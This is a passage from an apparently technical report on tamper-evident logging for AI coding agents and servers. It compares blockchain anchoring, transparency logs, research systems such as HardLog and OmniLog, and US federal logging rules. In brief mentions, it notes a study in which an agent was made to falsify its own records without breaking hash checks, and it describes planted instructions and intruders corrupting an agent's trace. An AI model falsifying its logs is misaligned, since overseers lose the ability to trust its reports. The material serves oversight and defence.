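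Closing a batch only after a fixed number of events can leave it open for a long time. If the limit is 100 events and a programmer stops work at 18:00 with 40 in the current batch, the batch stays open until the agent logs another 60 the next morning. It would be safer to close the batch after 100 events or five minutes, whichever comes first.

Sealing each entry with a new key would protect most events between anchors from being rewritten, but an intruder could still delete the events recorded since the last anchor.

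When the blockchain is unavailable, anchors stop arriving but the recorder lets the agent continue, so the number of open events grows. A dishonest operator could also delay an anchor to gain time to change the log, so someone outside the operator's control has to watch for late anchors.

### Choosing an outside party

A firm that uses Amazon's cloud may already have signed digests. CloudTrail, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records activity in a customer's account, such as an agent deleting a database. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Each hour it signs a digest file that lists those hashes and includes the previous digest file's signature. This feature is on by default for new trails, AWS's term for log configurations, according to its *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*.

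AWS does not check the files automatically, so the firm has to run the validation itself. AWS also puts the digest files in the same storage bucket as the logs. An attacker who controls the bucket could delete both, but could not forge AWS's signature. The firm can reduce this risk by copying the digest files to a separate account. The service does not protect a session file on a laptop, and the firm has to trust AWS, which would be a problem in a dispute with AWS.

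A timestamping service works with any log. The firm sends the service a digest, not the log itself, and gets back a signed receipt with the time. But the service will sign any digest, including digests of two conflicting versions of the same log. The firm also usually has to keep the receipts, and an intruder who finds them on the compromised machine can delete the latest ones along with the entries they cover.

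A public transparency log stores the digests itself, and its operator can prove that the log has only been added to. The operator could still show one history to the firm and another to an auditor, which is known as a split view. Laurie and colleagues warn that users of Certificate Transparency must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce this dependence on the operator. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw, checks a consistency proof for the new one and signs it. According to *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a user should require an inclusion proof for the entry, signatures on the root from the log and some of its witnesses, and no report of a different root from any witness. The operator could then show a split view only with the help of enough witnesses to satisfy the user.

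Witnesses do not judge a log's contents. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a witness to a firmware log, who cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Valsorda says that newer logs protect against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. Users of the newer logs also check inclusion proofs, whereas Certificate Transparency relies on the log's signed promise to include an entry.

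A private transparency log is less convincing. In Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2*, a developer explains that the project's own log worked correctly but "nobody trusts my log server". A new auditor had no earlier root to compare with the current one, so had to trust that the developer had always been honest. The developer replaced the log with Rekor, a public log of software signatures from the Sigstore project. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* says the new version has witnessing built in.

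Some of this infrastructure is still experimental. Geomys, a company that maintains open-source security software, runs a test witness that any listed log can use. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs and that no one will be paged if the witness goes down. A firm should not depend on a single witness of this kind.

The main differences are as follows, with cost ratings from *Agent Flight Recorder*:

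| Outside party | Whom the firm has to trust | Delay | Cost | What the outside party or the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's signed digests | The provider | Up to an hour for the digest file | Negligible | The provider already has the logs |
| Timestamping service | The service | The firm chooses how often to ask | Low | The service sees a digest and the time |
| Public log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Until the witnesses sign a new root | Low | Anyone can see a digest |
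| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Until the network accepts the digest | Medium | Anyone can see a digest, the sender's address and the time |

A digest doesn't reveal an entry's text, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm it by hashing the guess, and a short entry such as "approved" would be easy to guess. Publishing one root for 100 records makes checking guesses impractical for the public, and a random value in each entry protects against people who receive individual digests as part of a proof. If each batch holds 100 events, anyone who knows the firm's blockchain address can also tell from the timing of the batches how busy its agents are.

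### Does a log need a blockchain?

The case for a blockchain is strongest when a dispute arises between organisations that never agreed on a third party to trust. One firm's agent might pass a task to another firm's agent, which then causes damage. Each firm may distrust the other's log server, and it is too late to choose a timestamping service for entries already written. If both firms had published digests of their logs on a blockchain, a court could check either log without relying on its owner.

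The July intrusion involved two companies in roughly this position. METR's investigators depended on transcripts that OpenAI held. If OpenAI had published digests of those transcripts during the attack, outsiders could have checked later that the transcripts had not changed since. A timestamping service or a witnessed log would have worked as well, provided the outsiders trusted it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports that only the blockchain configuration allowed a neutral party to verify the log. That result follows from the choice of configurations, since no other configuration included an outside party. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the blockchain with signed digests or timestamps in practice.

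The firms still need to agree in advance which blockchain address belongs to which recorder. Otherwise a dishonest operator could publish two versions of its log from two addresses and later produce the more flattering one. They also need to agree on how to get access to the log's contents and the proofs, which the blockchain does not store.

Using a blockchain also requires the firm to pay fees that change with demand and to protect the key that signs its transactions. The recorder treats the first digest published for each batch number as the valid one, so an intruder with that key might publish false digests for future batches and make the real ones look like forgeries. The cheaper networks often rely on a single operator to order transactions. An outage at that operator may delay new anchors but does not invalidate earlier ones, and users can bypass the operator by submitting transactions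 directly to Ethereum.

The researchers themselves consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They expect a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. Most firms that run coding agents mainly need protection from an intruder or one of their own administrators, so they have little reason to choose one.

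### Conversations that people edit and delete

Merkle consistency proofs assume that old entries never change, but users of language models edit earlier prompts, ask for new answers and delete conversations. In an ordinary log, these changes would either count as tampering or have to be recorded as further entries. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a record designed to represent them directly.

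VCT stores each question and its answer as one entry, linked to the entry before it. If a user rewrites the third question, the system keeps the original and starts a second branch after the second entry. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches into a root for the conversation. Another tree combines the conversations into a root for the whole account, and both the user's device and the provider sign it. Neither can then change the history without invalidating the other's signature.

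When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a deletion record:

H("DEL_SESSION", old root, time of deletion)

The provider can then erase the text, but the account still records that a conversation existed and when the user deleted it. If a full copy is found on another machine, an investigator can recalculate its root and compare it with the old one. A device must have the account's latest state before it can delete anything, so that a deletion cannot conflict with a message from the user's phone. The user's devices also compare their signed roots to detect a provider that shows them different histories.

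In a test with 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text and file details per exchange, the security data was 0.9% of the size of the content. Adding a message, creating a branch or deleting a conversation took about 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. These figures exclude time spent on the network and the model. With exchanges of 41 bytes, the security data was three times the size of the content, so an agent that logs many short events would have a higher relative overhead.

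VCT does not cover theft of the user's signing key. An intruder who controlled the laptop could therefore sign false history as the user, although the provider would also have to sign it. The security analysis also excludes cases where the user and the provider conspire, but Xing and colleagues propose anchoring the account root publicly, which would expose a joint attempt to rewrite it later.

### What an anchor cannot prove

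An anchor shows that a record has not changed since the firm published its digest, but the record may have been false from the beginning. When Dai and colleagues made aider falsify its own records, the hash chain verified every time, and an anchor would have too. It would also verify anything an intruder writes after taking over the machine.

An anchored log can also be incomplete. The recorder records only the actions that pass through its gateway to the agent's tools. If the agent reaches a tool by another route, the recorder writes no entry, and the sequence numbers show no gap. "Agent Flight Recorder" suggests placing the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running, but the paper does not build or test this version. It would make it harder for an operator to disable the recorder secretly, but an agent could still act outside the gateway.

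Nobody can recover a deleted entry from its digest. An intruder who cannot forge the log may erase it instead, and the firm could then prove that 5,000 entries existed but could not read any of them. The firm therefore has to copy the entries off the machine, along with the digest, before the intruder can reach them. For an agent that logs 50 events a minute, the entries would come to about 26 KB a minute at the size measured in the tests.

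## HardLog and OmniLog: moving log entries out of reach within milliseconds

Copying log entries off a machine protects them only if the copy leaves before an intruder takes control. Operating systems researchers have spent years shortening the delay before entries leave the machine. Their designs record system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A busy server can make hundreds of thousands of these calls a second, so even a short delay can leave many entries exposed.

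### The exposure window on a busy host

The arithmetic is the same as for the time between anchors. On a host that logs 10,000 events a second, an intruder could still reach at most this many entries:

| Delay | Entries exposed |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50,000 |
| 1 second | 10,000 |
| 15 milliseconds | 150 |

A break-in that reaches the kernel can easily take several hundred milliseconds. A five-second batch could therefore contain the log entries for the whole attack, whereas a 15-millisecond delay would leave only the last entries exposed.

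The obvious remedy, sending each entry immediately and making the program wait until it arrives, is too slow when entries are frequent. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) found that sending 512 bytes to a drive over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, so a host producing 10,000 such entries a second would spend 0.9 seconds of every second sending them. A single 1 MB message took only 4.4 milliseconds, or about 2 microseconds for each 512 bytes. Most logging systems therefore collect entries into batches, sometimes for tens of seconds.

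### HardLog: a separate device for the log

HardLog adds a small computer with its own drive, which the researchers call an audit device, and connects it to the host by USB. It makes programs wait only for the system calls that are most useful to an attacker. An entry takes this path:

1. A program makes a system call, and the kernel writes an entry to a buffer in the host's memory.
2. The kernel checks whether the call is one of 11 critical types, which start or trace programs or change permissions.
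3. If it is, the host sends the whole buffer to the device and holds the program until the device confirms receipt.
4. If it is one of 33 less critical types, such as reading a file, the program continues and the host sends the entry within 15 milliseconds.
5. The device confirms as soon as the entry is in its memory, then writes it to its drive.

Attackers usually gain control through a critical call. In those cases, the log entries leading up to the takeover are already on the device when it happens.

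The device only adds entries to the end of its log. It keeps a counter that marks the next free position, and only an administrator with the right cryptographic key can reset the counter or delete old entries. An intruder with full control of the host can send false entries but cannot change or remove earlier ones. Filling the drive doesn't overwrite them either, because the device rejects new entries when it runs out of space. The design also includes about a second of backup power, so the device can save the entries in its memory if someone cuts the power.

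To read the log, an administrator connects to the device through the host. The connection is encrypted and each end checks the other's identity, so a compromised host cannot read or forge the messages it passes along. It can still block them, and the administrator would then have to recover the machine first, in person or through remote-management hardware. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving the device its own network card to avoid this problem. In their test, retrieving 1 GB of logs, roughly what an office machine produces in a day, took 26 seconds while the host was busy logging.

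The longest possible delay for a less critical entry is 2t + c, where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is a small allowance for interrupting other work. An entry that arrives just after a transfer has begun must wait for that transfer and then for its own. With a 1 MB buffer, t is about 6 milliseconds, so the limit is about 12 milliseconds plus c. In 1,000 tests that each flooded the log from 12 threads at once, the longest delay was under 15 milliseconds. With a 10 MB buffer, it rose to 83 milliseconds.

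If the buffer fills, the host pauses programs instead of dropping entries. This keeps the log complete, but an attacker could exploit the pauses to slow the machine down.

The test machine was a Linux desktop with a six-core Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. The audit device cost $120, half for a development board and half for its drive. Across eight programs, including a web browser, a web server and several databases, HardLog slowed the machine by an average of 6.3% compared with no logging. Auditd, the standard Linux audit system, slowed it by 9.5%.

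The slowdown varied widely between programs. The database Redis ran 48% slower with HardLog and 64% slower with auditd. HardLog did worse than auditd only on GNU Octave, a program for scientific calculations, because Octave made 73 critical calls a second and had to wait for the device each time.

### OmniLog's objections

All three HardLog researchers also worked on its successor, OmniLog. The OmniLog paper, *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), argues that 15 milliseconds is too long, because a simple tampering attempt on the researchers' own machine took only about 5.

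HardLog's 15 milliseconds is the longest delay under a deliberate flood, while the 5 milliseconds covers only the tampering, not the break-in before it. If an intruder needed 5 milliseconds to tamper with the log after taking control, HardLog would already have saved every entry made more than 10 milliseconds before the takeover. At 10,000 events a second, about 100 entries from before the takeover might still be exposed. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a better attack could be faster, which would expose closer to 150. They are right, but that is still a small part of the record.

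Their other objection is that audit systems log too few kinds of event. They listed the system calls in 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel from the previous 15 years, then checked which of those calls seven sets of audit rules would have logged. Five of the sets came from security standards, one from a Microsoft security product and one from earlier research, including HardLog. Depending on the standard, between 60 and 122 of the attacks would have left no entry. The Microsoft rules would have missed 80.

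HardLog's own rules did much better, missing only 11 attacks entirely, but on average they covered only 15.4% of the calls in an attack. This percentage counts every call equally, although one entry showing a strange program gaining administrator rights may be more useful than 50 showing that it read a file. The researchers compared lists of calls and did not ask investigators to reconstruct an attack from the remaining entries. The attacks used 146 different system calls in total, so a short list of rules will always miss some. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that an audit system should log every call.

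### How OmniLog protects an entry

OmniLog replaces HardLog's external device with protected memory inside the host. Modern processors can run a small program, here called the monitor, with more privileges than the operating system. The monitor reserves part of the memory and a separate drive, and the processor blocks the operating system from accessing either.

When a program makes a system call, the kernel creates a log entry and passes it to the monitor. The monitor copies the entry into protected memory before the kernel carries out the call. An intruder who gains control through that call therefore cannot change its entry or any earlier one.

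Protected memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so another trusted program later writes the entries to the reserved drive. Each processor core has two buffers, so one can fill while the other empties. If an intruder tries to erase the entries by restarting the computer, the monitor saves them to the drive before allowing the restart.

Logging every call is practical partly because OmniLog's entries are small. For the caching program Memcached, an average entry took 56 bytes, compared with 335 for auditd. Smaller entries can reduce the total log size even when there are more of them. The same Memcached workload produced 778 MB of logs with OmniLog and 3.3 GB with auditd under the narrower research rules. For the database SQLite, however, logs grew from 11 MB with auditd to 5.9 GB with OmniLog, because SQLite constantly makes calls that the narrower rules ignore.

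Gandhi and colleagues measured the delay by making a million very short system calls. On a desktop with an Intel processor, creating and protecting an entry took 5,324 processor cycles, or a little over a microsecond at the processor's top speed. On a small board with a much slower Arm processor, it took 4,795 cycles, or about 3 microseconds. Programs wait during this time, but the intruder cannot use it because the system call being logged has not yet run.

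Across eight programs, OmniLog added an average overhead of 3.6% on the Intel machine and 3.2% on the Arm board. Auditd added about 29% on each when it also logged every call. SQLite slowed down much more than the other programs under OmniLog because it made over 550,000 calls a second on each core. Neither prototype could return its logs to an administrator. The researchers describe adding this feature as ordinary engineering work, but an investigator could not use the system without it.

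### Custos and Nitro: detecting deletion

Custos and Nitro protect a log entry by authenticating it quickly, even if it stays on the host for longer. An intruder can still delete the entry, but a checker will detect that it is missing.

*CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses an enclave, a protected area inside an Intel processor that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave adds each log entry to a running digest and signs the digest when another machine requests a check. The signing key never leaves the enclave, so an intruder cannot forge a signature for an altered log. Adding an entry took 0.92 microseconds, fast enough for about a million entries a second.

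Machines running Custos also check one another at random and keep copies of the logs they have checked. The team tried this on 100 cloud machines, each producing about 32 entries a second. When each machine made four checks every 10 seconds, a machine was checked again within 10 seconds in 98.4% of cases, and always within 28 seconds. The checks added less than 3% to the network traffic needed to send the logs alone. An intruder who acts between checks can still destroy the latest entries, which at 10,000 events a second would number 100,000 after a 10-second gap.

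*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a newer system built with eBPF. This Linux feature lets administrators run small, restricted programs inside the kernel without rebuilding it. Nitro authenticates each entry as the kernel creates it and then replaces the key, which gives the log forward integrity. It also encrypts the stored authentication codes, so an intruder cannot shorten the log and present an old code as the latest one.

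In the researchers' tests, Nitro moved entries out of its first buffer every 200 milliseconds and out of the kernel every second, so an entry could spend up to 1.2 seconds in memory. At 10,000 events a second, that would leave 12,000 entries open to deletion, compared with 150 for HardLog. They accept this delay because any deletion would be detectable and moving entries less often reduces overhead.

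They also found that a log can lose most of its entries even when nobody is attacking the system. They ran Nitro and several other logging systems on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, using deliberately heavy workloads, and repeated each test 30 times. Nitro lost almost nothing, while the others lost between 31% and 98% of their log data. QuickLog2, which adds authentication to auditd, lost more than 90% in most of the tests and often crashed. In the HardLog study, Ahmad and colleagues set auditd to make programs wait when its queue was full, and a firm that uses auditd should check whether its own is set the same way.

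The Nitro team also tried adding their authentication method to eAudit, an existing eBPF logger with no protection against tampering. The combination was slow and lost a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that designers should build logging and authentication together. This is one of the few direct measurements of a retrofit, but the team had no reason to perfect the combination, which it was comparing with its own new system.

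Detection also has a weakness that HardLog avoids. A crash may erase the latest entries or authentication codes from a machine's memory. The log then fails its check as it would after tampering, and an investigator may be unable to tell which happened.

### Why the overheads cannot be ranked

| System | Reported overhead | Compared with | Events logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | 6.3% on average | No logging | 44 system calls |
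| OmniLog | 3.2% (Arm), 3.6% (Intel) | No logging | All system calls |
| Custos | 1.3% to 6.4% | Auditd already running | A selection similar to HardLog's |
| Nitro | 2 to 10 times lower than its rivals in everyday programs | Other loggers | 68 system calls |

The two studies don't establish that OmniLog has about half the overhead of HardLog, because the results depend heavily on the choice of events and the test machine. Even auditd's overhead was 9.5% in one study and about 29% in the other. Instead of running HardLog, Gandhi and colleagues tested a version of auditd that discards each entry after creating it, and argued that HardLog would be slower than that.

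Custos's figures don't include the slowdown from auditd itself. If auditd slowed a program by 9.5% and Custos added 2%, the total would be about 12%. Paccagnella and colleagues ran their speed tests on a real enclave, but the rented machines in the 100-machine test had no enclaves, so they simulated them in software.

Nitro's figures measure processor time, which differs from how long a user waits because a logger on an otherwise idle core uses processor time without delaying anyone. The OmniLog team ran every test on the Intel machine inside a virtual machine, including the one without logging, so their 3.6% excludes the overhead of virtualisation itself. They expect that overhead to be small in a finished product.

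### What carries over to AI agents

None of the programs in these tests was an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference from the results.

A system-call log would show much of what an agent did on the machine. For example, if a coding agent ran a downloaded script that was recorded in its trace as running the tests, the system-call log would show which program started, which files it opened and which address it contacted. If the script had opened the password file, the log would contradict the trace. The log would also include programs that the agent started outside its usual tools, which the harness might never record.

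The kernel's log would not show why the agent ran the script. The prompt and the model's reply usually travel over an encrypted connection, so the kernel records only that a program sent and received data. An investigator looking for a planted instruction still needs the agent's trace. If the harness recorded the process number of each command it started, the investigator could go from one line of the trace to the system calls that followed. Otherwise, the investigator would have to find the right few hundred calls among perhaps millions by timestamp.

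Agent traces are also much easier to move quickly. An agent that logs 50 events a minute produces 12,000 times fewer entries than the host in the earlier example. A five-second batch would leave about four of them exposed, and a 15-millisecond delay would usually leave none. The entries are larger, since a single tool result can be tens of kilobytes, but HardLog's device accepted 1 MB in about 6 milliseconds, so a 60 KB entry should take less than half a millisecond.

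An agent could therefore wait for confirmation of every entry, whereas HardLog waits only for critical calls. Even a log server on another network might be fast enough. At 50 entries a minute, if the server took 50 milliseconds to confirm each one, the agent would wait 2.5 seconds in every minute, or about 4% of the time. It would spend much of the remaining time waiting for the model anyway. The harness should send the entry for a tool call before it runs the tool, since the call might be what lets the intruder in. Using a log server is much simpler than building special hardware, but the agent would have to stop whenever it lost its connection to the server.

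Moving log entries out of reach quickly helps less for agents than for the kernel. HardLog and OmniLog both assume that the kernel logs accurately until an intruder takes it over, which is hard to do from an ordinary user account. An attacker with no special rights may be able to change an agent's harness, and the device would then protect the false entries the harness produces. The kernel's log is useful here because the same attacker could not alter it without first breaking into the kernel.

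### Using these designs on real machines

HardLog needs a device on every machine. At the prototype's price, devices for 500 laptops would cost $60,000, excluding installation, although Ahmad and colleagues expect manufacturers could build the device into a computer's main board for much less. The prototype also needs a dedicated USB connection, which is awkward on a laptop with two ports. An employee could unplug the device, and the researchers exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

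OmniLog suits laptops better because most of the hardware it needs is already in the processor. The prototypes used ordinary processor features and a second drive, although Zhao and colleagues describe OmniLog as depending on an external device. A firm would still have to install the monitor beneath the operating system and stop employees from changing the settings. That may be difficult with programmers, who often have administrator rights on their own machines. All four systems are research prototypes for Linux, so a firm whose programmers use Windows or macOS would need a different version.

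Logs are harder to protect on cloud servers, because a customer cannot plug a device into a rented virtual machine and the cloud provider controls the layer where OmniLog's monitor would run. Rented protected environments, based on AMD's SEV or Intel's SGX and TDX, keep data secret from the provider but leave the provider in control of storage and power. Gandhi and colleagues explain that OmniLog cannot work in these environments because somebody could switch the machine off before OmniLog had saved the log. The provider could offer such logging itself, but the customer would then have to trust the provider.

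Nitro is the easiest of the four to use in the cloud. It ran on virtual machines in the tests and needs no special hardware or rebuilt kernel, only permission to load eBPF programs. A customer who rents a container on a shared kernel would probably not have that permission. Because Nitro cannot prevent deletion, the firm would have to send the entries to separate storage as often as practical.

HardLog and OmniLog both stop the computer's normal work when the log drive fills up, so whoever looks after the machines has to collect and clear the logs in time. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a 64 GB drive would last a few months at up to 1 GB a day. SQLite produced several gigabytes of logs in a single test under OmniLog, and a program logging at that rate could fill the same drive within a day.

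## The US federal logging mandate: adding logs after a breach, and what it cost

HardLog and OmniLog start protecting a log as soon as they are installed, but many organisations improve their logging only after a break-in exposes the gaps. In 2021 the US government began a retrofit of this kind across its civilian agencies. It did not involve AI, but auditors tracked its progress, so it provides evidence about adding logs late that is not yet available for AI systems.

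The break-in came through SolarWinds, whose network-monitoring software many agencies used. A foreign attacker entered the company's networks in September 2019, according to *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The campaign came to light only in December 2020. An executive order in May 2021 called for better logs, and in August the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued detailed rules for them.

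### Four levels and a two-year deadline

The rules, known as M-21-31, came from OMB's acting director. Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, sorted logs into four categories by their usefulness for detecting attacks, and gave agencies a deadline for each level of coverage:

| Level | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline |
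|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Some of the most useful category are missing or incomplete | None |
| EL1, basic | All of the most useful category | August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | The next two categories as well | February 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | All four categories | August 2023 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff could search them easily, and then for 18 months in cheaper cold storage. They had to keep full copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

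Young did not leave protection against tampering for the later levels. To reach EL1, an agency already had to address all five properties of a usable log:

- Completeness: if logging stopped unexpectedly, an alert had to reach the responsible staff in near real time, and they had to investigate promptly.
- Integrity: agencies had to protect logs cryptographically and compare them with stored hashes, both periodically and whenever somebody opened them.
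- Survival: current logs had to go promptly to a backup, such as a central server or write-once media.
- Attribution: entries had to include the user and the command "where appropriate".
- Confidentiality: only people whose jobs required it could open the logs, and the agency had to record who did.

A firm could use most of this list for its coding agents today. However, the mandate predates them, so its categories do not include prompts or model replies. If an agent ran a command on a Windows server, the mandate would require logging the command but not the text that led the agent to run it.

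### Three agencies out of 23

GAO found that three of 23 civilian agencies had reached EL3 by the final deadline. Another three were at EL1 and the remaining 17 at EL0. Government Executive (2023) named the three at EL3 as the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture.

An agency at EL0 did not necessarily have poor logs. Young's levels applied to an agency and all its components, so a department with dozens of offices stayed at EL0 if one office lacked one required log. An agency that had raised its coverage from 20% to 95% would have received the same rating as one that had done nothing. The count shows that 17 agencies had not finished the most important part, but not how much they had left to do.

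Over the same period, the agencies made more progress on a related requirement, installing endpoint detection and response tools, which monitor individual machines for signs of attack. GAO reports that all 23 had started and that 16 covered at least 80% of their machines by August 2023. The two results are not directly comparable, since the target for these tools allowed gaps. Still, an agency can buy a detection tool from one supplier and install it on many machines, whereas M-21-31 required it to collect records from firewalls, databases, cloud services and email systems and store them with consistent timestamps.

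Agencies told GAO that staff shortages, technical difficulties with event logging, and limits on sharing threat information held back their preparations for incidents in general. GAO made 20 recommendations to 19 agencies. Sixteen of the 19 agreed, and the other three took no position.

Nobody appears to have published the total cost of the mandate. GAO notes that an agency may need to buy storage to expand its logging, but the sums it lists cover cybersecurity as a whole, so they cannot be used to estimate what a logging retrofit costs each agency. The sums include about $10.9 billion for civilian agencies in the president's 2023 budget, 11% more than the year before, and $1 billion that Congress added in 2021 to a fund for modernising government technology.

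### A log that cost extra

In June 2023, two months before the final deadline, State Department staff noticed unusual access to the department's mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft attributed the intrusion to a group in China that it calls Storm-0558. The group had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read email at more than 20 organisations.

The State Department caught the intrusion through a log event called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens a message and which application they use. At the time, Microsoft supplied this event only with a more expensive licence, which the department had bought. Customers with the standard licence had no such entries to search.

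M-21-31 had already put Microsoft's advanced audit logs in the most useful category, so every agency that used the service should have had them by August 2022. State was not among the three agencies that reached EL3, and no agency was at EL2, so GAO must have rated it EL1 or EL0. Although State was far behind on the mandate, it found the intruder because it had the right log and somebody was watching it.

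In July 2023 Microsoft said it would include more of these logs in its standard licences at no extra charge, and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies, tested the free logs with Microsoft at a few agencies before extending them to all, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). CISA also published a guide to using them in investigations.

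Microsoft also had a logging gap, which free logs for customers could not fill. It could not establish how the group had obtained the signing key, and said that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

### The 2026 replacement

OMB withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB's new director, Vought (2026), credits the mandate with improving agencies' basic capabilities. But he argues that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, were "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". He gives no figures to support this. Federal News Network reports that the data became expensive to keep and that agencies needed more advanced tools to make sense of it.

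Agencies must now give priority to two uses of logs: spotting attacks as they happen, and investigating them afterwards. The main changes are:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention for most logs | 12 months active, then 18 months cold | 6 months searchable, and 12 months in total |
| What receives a rating | The whole agency, including every component | Each information system |
| Coverage at the lowest passing level | All logs in the most useful category | Required logs from 50% of the system's assets |
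| First level that requires hashing | EL1 | Level 3 |
| Time allowed for the highest level with a deadline | 24 months | 320 days from CISA's guidance |

Cutting retention from 30 months to 12 reduces the amount of logs in storage by 60% if the daily volume stays the same. Rating each system separately is also an improvement, because an agency can report that, for example, 70% of its systems have reached a level. Under the old rules, it could have reported only a failure.

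The weaker requirements on tampering are harder to justify by cost, since hashing a log takes little computing power. At Level 1 Vought requires only that agencies store their logs, and at Level 2 that they also encrypt them in storage. An intruder with the log store's credentials could change entries at either level, and no rule at those levels requires anyone to check. Level 3 adds regular hashing but does not specify where to keep the hashes. If an agency keeps them beside the logs, the same intruder could replace both.

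The retention rules also conflict. The minimum baseline requires logs to be searchable for six months, but a system can reach Level 3 with only three months. The ratings don't require six months until Level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every target that has a deadline and still fall short of the baseline, unless its own logging plan requires the longer period.

The deadlines depended on CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture*, the detailed guidance that agencies must follow. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Counted from that date, the deadlines are 18 November 2026 for submitting plans, 18 December for reaching Level 1, 16 February 2027 for Level 2 and 6 July 2027 for Level 3. CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure their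 logging against the guidance, which includes self-assessment tools (Help Net Security, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

This schedule left 210 days between the withdrawal of the old rules and the first new level. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm this might do, while another observer praised the new approach. Agencies could keep the logging they had already built, but they had less reason to finish it during those seven months.

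The new rules cover AI systems as part of an agency's information systems but don't list any records specific to them. Vought asks CISA to explain how agencies can use AI to analyse logs, but he does not ask agencies to keep an agent's prompts or the documents it read. He also requires logs to show the identity behind each operation. This would matter for agents, which can easily fail the requirement, as OpenAI's shared credential shows.

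### What late logging can repair

A retrofit improves the record from the day it starts, for example by adding missing fields or giving each agent its own identity. It cannot recover events that nobody logged, and anchoring the surviving logs would not prove that they were accurate before they were anchored.

When Microsoft widened access to its logs, customers on the standard licence gained a record of future access to their mailboxes, but they still had no record of what Storm-0558 had opened in May and June. They had to depend on Microsoft's own investigation for that. Similarly, M-21-31 was issued almost two years after the attacker entered SolarWinds' networks, and agencies had another year to reach even the first logging level.

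Longer retention has the same limit, because it can save only entries that still exist. About 15 months passed between the first SolarWinds breach and its discovery. A company that kept logs for 12 months, the minimum Vought set, would have lost the first three months, which might include the record of how the attacker got in. The 30 months that Young required would have covered the whole period.

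Missing evidence also affects behaviour before an incident. In an October 2026 economic model by Gans and Holden, audits deter wrongdoing only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it.

### Why firms discard logs

Private companies face the same pressure on costs. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises in 2026. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports that half of the organisations discard or never collect logs, and that those organisations lose 86% of them on average. If the other half kept everything, the average loss across all the organisations would be 43%.

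Two thirds of the organisations thought their approach to logging cost more than it was worth. They spent an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools, about half of their monitoring budget. Those running AI workloads also reported sharp growth in data volume.

These figures need some caution because Dynatrace benefits if companies conclude that their current logging tools cost too much. The survey also relies on managers' beliefs about their systems, and a discarded log may be a duplicate or a routine status message that no investigator would miss. For incident planning, a more useful finding may be that the teams that decide what to delete are often responsible for spending, not security. Help Net Security points out that they may delete evidence that another department will need months later.

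### A storage budget for 1,000 agents

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents and each makes 200 tool calls a day, or 200,000 in total. If each call's log entry takes 20 KB, which is enough for the command, its result and a good deal of surrounding detail, the firm produces 4 GB of logs a day.

The volume grows quickly if the firm also stores everything the model could see at each call, because each request repeats the conversation so far. If the context averages 400 KB, the same agents produce 80 GB a day, most of it repeated text.

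The prices below are assumptions, rounded from recent US list prices, and a firm should replace them with its own quotes. Plain cloud storage costs $0.023 per GB a month. Loading a GB into a searchable index costs $0.50 with a basic log service and $4 with a security platform that also looks for attacks. These loading prices exclude any fee for keeping the data searchable. The firm keeps everything for a year.

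| | 20 KB per call | 400 KB per call |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 4 GB | 80 GB |
| Data held after one year | 1.46 TB | 29.2 TB |
| Plain storage, per year once the store holds a full year | $403 | $8,059 |
| Loading into a basic index, per year | $730 | $14,600 |
| Loading into a security platform, per year | $5,840 | $116,800 |

Even the most expensive combination would cost less than 5% of the average spending in the Dynatrace survey. But the security platform costs more than 14 times as much as plain storage for the same data, so the firm should think about what it needs to search.

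Saving each call as a separate file can also add to the cost. If the storage provider charges half a cent per 1,000 files written, this would add another $365 a year, almost as much as storing the 20 KB entries. Batching calls would avoid most of that charge but leave entries exposed for longer.

#### Storing repeated text once

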